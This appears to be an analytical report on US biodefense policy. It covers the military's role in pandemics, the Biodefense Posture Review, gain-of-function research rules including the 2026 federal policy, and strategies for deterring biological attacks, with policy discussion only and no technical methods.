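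The military has long provided defense support of civil authorities, meaning help to civilian agencies in a domestic emergency. DiEuliis said that the civilian response to COVID-19 relied heavily on this help and quickly depleted the department's own stocks of protective equipment, even simple items like nitrile gloves. She wanted the department to balance helping civilians with protecting its forces, but did not say where that balance should lie.

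Thomas Cullison, a retired admiral, and J. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want the military to do more in pandemics. *Bring DOD Fully into the Mix of Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Cullison and Morrison, 2022) notes that during COVID-19 thousands of troops worked in overstretched hospitals and public health services, and military logistics and contracting experts helped get vaccines made and delivered in record time. But agencies usually call on the military late, to fill an embarrassing gap. It then has to improvise, and the capacity it builds declines once the emergency is over. Cullison and Morrison want the department involved in civilian planning from the start, with money set aside in advance, and they want it to rehearse regularly for pandemics, as it does for hurricanes and earthquakes.

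Cullison and Morrison accept that the department's help had drawbacks. Patients at military hospitals found it harder to get routine care, and civilian hospitals needed the same intensive-care doctors and nurses who treat the wounded in war. The department was also considering how to cut more than 12,000 uniformed health staff, as Congress had ordered.

Better planning would address part of DiEuliis's concern. If the department knows in advance that civilians will need gloves, it can buy more, but intensive-care nurses take years to train and each can work in only one place at a time. Many reservists also have civilian medical jobs, so calling them up can take staff from one hospital to help another. With more planning, officials would at least have to decide before an emergency how many people the military can spare.

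The Defense Department's current plan does not settle what it should do in a pandemic. In a report to Congress, the department (2025) says that Northern Command, the military headquarters that leads pandemic planning, approved the plan in October 2021. The plan is meant to sustain readiness, carry out missions worldwide and support civil authorities "as directed", but this statement of purpose does not rank the three aims. The department also describes the plan as a framework for other commands to use in writing their own plans, and says it cannot be executed as it stands.

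According to the same report, some parts of the military practise for pandemics more than others. Northern Command and the military's medical intelligence centre hold a pandemic exercise every year, and the Air Force and Navy have regular exercises too. But European Command's last pandemic exercise was in September 2018, and Central Command, which covers the Middle East, runs no joint exercises specifically on pandemics, though it includes the subject in others.

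### Waiting for civilian tests

DiEuliis's other concern on the podcast was the military's dependence on civilian agencies. The department has its own programme for threats such as anthrax or a recreated smallpox virus, where it controls the funding and develops its own tests and treatments. But for ordinary illness it uses the same medicine as everyone else, which DiEuliis said left it "completely at the mercy of the public health community". In 2020 it had to wait for the CDC and other health authorities to provide tests, and readiness was "somewhat compromised".

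Giordano's answer to such conflicts was "coopetition", in which competing groups depend on one another enough that none can succeed alone. He applied it mainly to countries, but also to competition for resources within a country. It does not fit the testing problem very well, because the military already depended on CDC and that did not help when CDC's test failed.

The department could develop its own pandemic tests. It would still need virus samples and FDA's permission, so its tests might not arrive before anyone else's. But they would give the country a backup if CDC failed again. DiEuliis wanted many suppliers instead of one for much the same reason.

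### The Biodefense Posture Review

In November 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review of how the department organises itself against biological threats. The resulting Biodefense Posture Review came out in August 2023. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the review found gaps in preparation and a limited capacity to respond to dangers ranging from Russian weapons to drug-resistant bacteria. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense counted 57 recommendations in it.

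The main reform was a Biodefense Council of senior officials to coordinate policy, research and spending across the department. The Defense Department's *DOD Unveils Collaborative Biodefense Reforms in Posture Review* says the review also emphasises training and exercises that would show where units fall short. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review* (2023) records a launch event at which Morrison linked the review to a request for $812 million in new money. He thought the council should be judged by whether it made decisions and shaped budgets or only shared information.

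These reforms address DiEuliis's complaint about tests better than her complaint about supplies. The review favours countermeasures that do not depend on knowing the threat in advance, and would push the department's chemical and biological defence programme towards pandemics. Such a programme could start developing a test for a new virus without waiting for CDC. A council of defence officials has much less control over civilian demand for gloves and nurses. Exercises could help with that, provided the scenarios include a governor asking for medical staff whom a commander also needs.

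Albert Mauroni objects to the Biodefense Posture Review for reasons similar to those he gives against a single national biodefense strategy. In *The Biodefense Posture Review Needs Focus to Succeed*, Mauroni (2023) argues that the military should keep three missions separate: preventing disease among its troops, working with other countries on health, and defending against biological weapons. Each already has its own offices and budget, and he thinks the review never shows where the supposed gaps between them are. He would leave pandemic work to the Defense Health Agency, which had a budget of about $37 billion, in cooperation with the civilian health department.

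Mauroni's best evidence is from the Gulf War. In the 1980s the Army's medical agencies moved most of their research money from biological weapons to natural diseases, which they considered the greater risk. In 1990 American troops went to Saudi Arabia to face an enemy with a biological weapons programme, and they didn't have enough vaccine against anthrax or botulinum toxin. Natural disease makes soldiers sick every year and a biological attack may never come, so more of a shared budget will tend to go to natural disease over time. Mauroni says defence officials have repeatedly moved money this way over the past 15 years.

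This is a good reason to protect the budget for defence against weapons, but it does not address DiEuliis's point about waiting for tests. The Defense Health Agency would still have to wait if its civilian partners were late. The agency could pay for its own pandemic testing programme, which would meet her concern without taking money from that budget.

*DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026) describes the department's 2026 agreement with NIH, which may offer another way because, as Mauroni notes, the countermeasures it covers include diagnostic tests. With NIH paying, the military could gain experience with pandemic tests without using its weapons-defence money. But the agreement will help readiness only if the tests reach troops early in an outbreak.

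Mauroni also says that COVID-19 had a minimal effect on the armed forces' day-to-day operations. Deborah Rosenblum, the assistant secretary who helped lead the review, largely agreed at the launch that readiness had held up, but she thought it would be wrong to conclude that the force was safe. She has the better argument, because COVID-19 was mild in most young adults. Only two of the 238 infected sailors in the Roosevelt study went to hospital. Even so, the disease spread to three other carriers and at least two dozen other naval vessels. Influenza and pneumonia sickened 20 to 40 percent of Army and Navy personnel during the First World War, and a disease like that would test the military much more severely.

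Congress has required new posture reviews in 2026 and 2029. In March 2026 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency article *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) described an update as "upcoming". In September the Atlantic Council was still urging the White House to order one, and none appears to have come out by early December.

The Army has written its own biodefense strategy, which aims to prepare it to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*). This is closer to what Mauroni wants, since he thinks each service should be responsible for preparing its own forces. But the Army cannot decide for the whole department how much equipment and how many medical staff to lend to civilians, or whether the military should have its own pandemic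 tests.

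## How does she propose to prevent laboratory accidents and deter biological attacks?

DiEuliis has also written about preventing outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* (2022), she and Giordano asked, as a hypothetical, whether the existing rules would have been good enough if COVID-19 had started with a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses.

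DiEuliis and Giordano did not claim that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. They saw ample evidence that it was not a weapon, and some support for both a natural jump from animals and a leak. U.S. intelligence agencies had not settled the question either. But DiEuliis and Giordano thought the possibility of a leak was reason enough to examine the rules.

Those rules mostly concern gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The policy debate is about research that makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for and to prepare vaccines. An altered pathogen could infect a laboratory worker, or somebody could steal it. DiEuliis and Giordano consider the research a critical tool in preparing for outbreaks, so they looked for ways to make it safer.

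### Safer research, at home and abroad

The United States had paid for some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. U.S. policy already required foreign laboratories that study select agents with American money to accept site inspections and staff background checks. DiEuliis and Giordano ask how strictly these requirements were enforced, and they want the government to vet foreign laboratories more thoroughly before funding such work. Better enforcement might not have been enough in Wuhan, because most bat coronaviruses are not select agents.

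They also want other countries to routinely assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. U.S. policy required researchers to identify the risks before starting, and to show that they could reduce them and that the benefits outweighed them. During a pause in funding for some of this research between 2014 and 2017, NIH supported a study that included an imagined coronavirus leak. The study found that strict American safety rules made a leak quite unlikely, but that an escaped virus could start outbreaks in several countries unless communities responded strongly. Because the low likelihood of a leak depends on American precautions, it is little evidence of the risk at laboratories with weaker ones.

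DiEuliis and Giordano suggest that machine learning could replace some experiments by predicting which mutations would help a virus spread to people, so that nobody has to create the living virus. They admit that hackers could steal the results. Predictions can also be wrong, and the most direct way to check a surprising one may be to create the virus and test it.

On accidents, they point out that countries must report outbreaks of international concern to the World Health Organization (WHO), but that it is unclear how this applies to an infected laboratory worker. They want routine international reporting of such infections. Few laboratories will volunteer this information if the main result is blame, and the argument over Wuhan has probably made them more cautious.

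The United States may soon improve its own reporting. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards. The draft would require institutions with NIH funding to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, according to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026). That would give officials a fuller record of what goes wrong in laboratories, though only for one country.

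The last proposal concerns attribution. Investigators can study a pathogen's genes for signs of engineering and clues to its origin, but DiEuliis and Giordano complain that the United States has never chosen standard tools for doing this in an outbreak. They want the government to select and fund such standards and share them with other countries. Without agreed methods, two laboratories can reach different answers, and each government can believe the one it prefers.

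### From "what if" to "highly likely"

In *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) call it "highly likely" that a precursor of the COVID-19 virus escaped from the Wuhan institute by accident. They write that they had argued this before, but their 2022 commentary left the question open. Their evidence, which includes news reports on the views of German intelligence and the CIA, is thin support for "highly likely", and the CIA had low confidence in its own judgement. Their recommendations do not depend on this claim, because a serious laboratory accident is possible whatever happened in Wuhan.

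Giordano and DiEuliis oppose an outright ban on gain-of-function research because a U.S. ban would not bind other countries, and rivals might use it to get ahead. They would let the work continue under stricter conditions. Researchers would first have to show that no safer method could answer their question, an approach they call "biosecurity by design". Work on possible pandemic pathogens would take place only at the highest level of laboratory containment or an enhanced version of the level below it. A global body, perhaps under the WHO, would set common rules and monitor the research.

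Their objection to a national ban also applies to this global body, since a government that would ignore an American ban could refuse international inspectors too. The United States has withdrawn from the WHO. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at the March 2026 Livermore workshop noted that the number of high-containment laboratories is growing and that no international standards exist for them. Voluntary standards among willing countries would be a more realistic start.

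The paper is also inconsistent about openness. It warns that unrestricted publication could help adversaries, yet it proposes that every project list its biological results and products, phase by phase, in an internationally transparent repository. A register of who is doing what kind of work, where and with what precautions would allow most of the same oversight without revealing the results.

### The United States chooses a ban

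On 5 May 2025, before the paper came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, cancelled the 2024 oversight policy and gave officials 120 days to write a new one. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, complained of vague definitions and a policy vacuum. The vacuum lasted well over a year because the new policy was more than ten months late.

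The new rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibit federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven results. These include a pathogen that spreads more easily and one that escapes an existing vaccine. An independent board must first review any project that might produce such a result, normally within 90 days. A scientist who gets one unexpectedly must stop work and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to ineligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

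Parts of the policy resemble what DiEuliis and Giordano wanted. It requires risk-benefit assessments and makes agencies check that foreign laboratories meet American standards. It also exempts purely computational research unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved.

The bans on federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, which apply however safe the laboratory is, go against DiEuliis and Giordano's advice. In 2022 they wanted American advisers to work with "peer competitors" as well as allies on overseeing the research. Withholding the money spares the United States a share of the responsibility for an accident there, but it also gives up a funder's leverage to demand inspections. The policy does not stop privately funded research either, and according to its text, doing so would take new legislation.

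It is hard to tell how much the policy forbids. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh the possible benefit to medical countermeasures against the harm, so a scientist may not know in advance whether a project is banned, needs review or is unaffected. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the reactions of two American specialists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who has written with DiEuliis, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general.

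Gronvall's fear has some basis in what happened under the executive order. According to the same article, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions last until agencies issue guidance and set up the review board. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Agencies had until mid-November to tell institutions how to apply the rules. Worked examples of permitted and forbidden projects would probably help more than another definition.

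### Why defence may not be enough

When an outbreak's origin is unknown, investigators have to determine whether it was natural, an accident or an attack. Giordano and DiEuliis argued in 2025 that this is essential to deterrence, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment.

*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study from NDU's INSS, is dated 2025 but came out in March 2026. Giordano's *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* (2026) names DiEuliis, Justin Anderson, Catherine Ellis and Sarah Gamberini as contributors to it, so the study's ideas are not hers alone. The team reviewed existing policy, interviewed specialists and held two roundtables at NDU in the winter and spring of 2025. It concluded that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological weapons and that the Defense Department cannot supply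 one by itself.

The Framework starts from the Defense Department's general approach to deterrence, which has three parts. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will not achieve its aim, for example because the target has vaccines and good surveillance. Deterrence by cost imposition means threatening consequences that outweigh the benefits. Encouraging restraint means giving a government reasons to think it will be better off not attacking.

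A simple calculation shows how the first two work together. Suppose a government values a successful attack at 100 points and expects a 50 percent chance of success, for an expected gain of 50. It would lose 200 points if punished, but it sees only a 10 percent chance of being identified and punished. The expected loss is 20, so the attack looks worthwhile. Better defences could reverse this by cutting the chance of success to 15 percent, and better attribution could do so by raising the chance of punishment to 30 percent. Smaller improvements in both could also be enough. If the chance of success fell to 30 percent and the chance of punishment rose to 20 percent, the government would expect to gain 30 points and lose 40. Nobody knows the real numbers, and leaders do not always reason this way, but a country with imperfect defences gains from being able to identify an attacker.

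Deterrence also has four requirements: the country must be able to do what it threatens, it must communicate the threat, the adversary must understand it, and the threat must be credible. Biology makes several of these difficult. For example, officials have to reveal how well they can trace a pathogen for that ability to deter anyone, but revealing it may show an attacker what to avoid.

In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (March 2026), DiEuliis and Giordano argue that denial is insufficient because surveillance may miss a new pathogen at first and countermeasures take time to develop, make and distribute. People fall ill in the meantime, so even a good defence leaves an attacker some hope of success.

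Threats of punishment are meant to fill that gap, but they depend on attribution, which can take years. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the anthrax letters, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. A president who wanted to retaliate would need to persuade allies and the public, perhaps by revealing secret intelligence, while the accused government offered its own explanation.

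Recent cuts have made the task harder. The Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or close several offices that work on these weapons, including the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. NDU has also shrunk the centre that produced the Framework.

### Acting before an attack

DiEuliis and Giordano would therefore act earlier, against the weapons programme itself. One approach, which they call disruption, delays or interferes with a programme through export controls, sanctions, cyber operations and the seizure of equipment. The other, diminishment, reduces a country's ability to develop biological weapons over time, and might involve limiting access to specialised laboratory equipment, screening foreign investment, and restricting visas and academic partnerships.

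Much of this is prevention more than deterrence. A programme that cannot get equipment may fail even if its leaders still want the weapon. The advantage is that the United States would not have to wait for an attack and then prove who was responsible, but it would still have to identify the programme. Biological weapons research can look very much like vaccine research, so the United States could mistakenly sanction a legitimate laboratory. Some of the Livermore participants were also sceptical of official threat assessments because so little public information supports them.

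The controls could also harm the country's own defences. DiEuliis and Giordano acknowledge that the controls might impede useful research or make weapons work more secretive. They call for balance but don't say how to achieve it. DiEuliis and her colleagues had warned of this kind of conflict before COVID-19. Vaccine developers started from a virus genome that came from a Chinese scientist working with a colleague in Australia. Broad limits on academic partnerships could slow the next such exchange, so narrow controls on particular equipment or institutions would be easier to defend.

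Better attribution and threats of punishment will do little to deter an attacker who is willing to be identified. A government that expects to be overthrown anyway, for example, has little to lose. Terrorists usually want to be identified, but the Livermore participants thought this made biological weapons unattractive to them, because such attacks are slow to become apparent and hard to claim credit for. The participants worried more about apocalyptic groups, which may simply want to kill, but judged them too few and too small to succeed.

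DiEuliis and Giordano are less reassuring, saying that biotechnology is putting these capabilities within reach of small groups and even skilled individuals. If they are right, sanctions and export controls designed for governments will miss much of the danger, and defence will matter more again. Concern has grown since both texts appeared in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the administration reviving biosecurity work it had cut, amid fears that AI could help attackers.

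### Nuclear threats and the limits of the evidence

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to answer a non-nuclear strategic attack with nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024) argues against relying on this to deter biological attacks. A nuclear threat works best when everyone will know at once who attacked, and extending it to biological attacks could weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The commentary instead recommends early detection, protective equipment and faster countermeasures, all forms of deterrence by denial. It also recommends that governments air their suspicions under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, with evidence that outsiders can check.

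This is a good case against nuclear threats, but the commentary goes too far in concluding that uncertain attribution makes deterrence by punishment inapplicable. Governments can impose sanctions or expel diplomats on weaker evidence than they would need for a military strike. DiEuliis and Giordano want proportionate responses, which they say may be diplomatic, economic or military, and their essay does not propose nuclear ones. The treaty procedure also has problems, because the convention has no system for verifying compliance, and the Livermore participants thought it had proved unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members.

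The summary of the same workshop also says that "bio-deterrence seems to operate weakly" and that nobody has a good explanation for why states and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons. The taboo against them may be stronger than people think, or attackers may find other weapons more useful. The rarity of attacks is therefore poor evidence that American deterrence has worked. The participants still expected fast detection and credible attribution to make an attack less attractive, and they wanted separate strategies for different attackers.

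The Framework cannot resolve this doubt because it relies largely on expert judgement. Officials and specialists can judge which agencies lack a plan, but they know much less about what would change a foreign leader's mind. Many also come from the same small circle. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study and co-hosted its launch. Tune reports that the Pentagon's Robert Kadlec gave the keynote there. Kadlec had also co-written the report that Giordano and DiEuliis cite on poor safety at the Wuhan institute.

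Attribution is easier to test than deterrence. The government could give several laboratories harmless samples whose origin only the organisers know, and ask officials to decide within a few weeks whom they would hold responsible. Repeated trials would show how long an answer takes and how often officials blame the wrong country.
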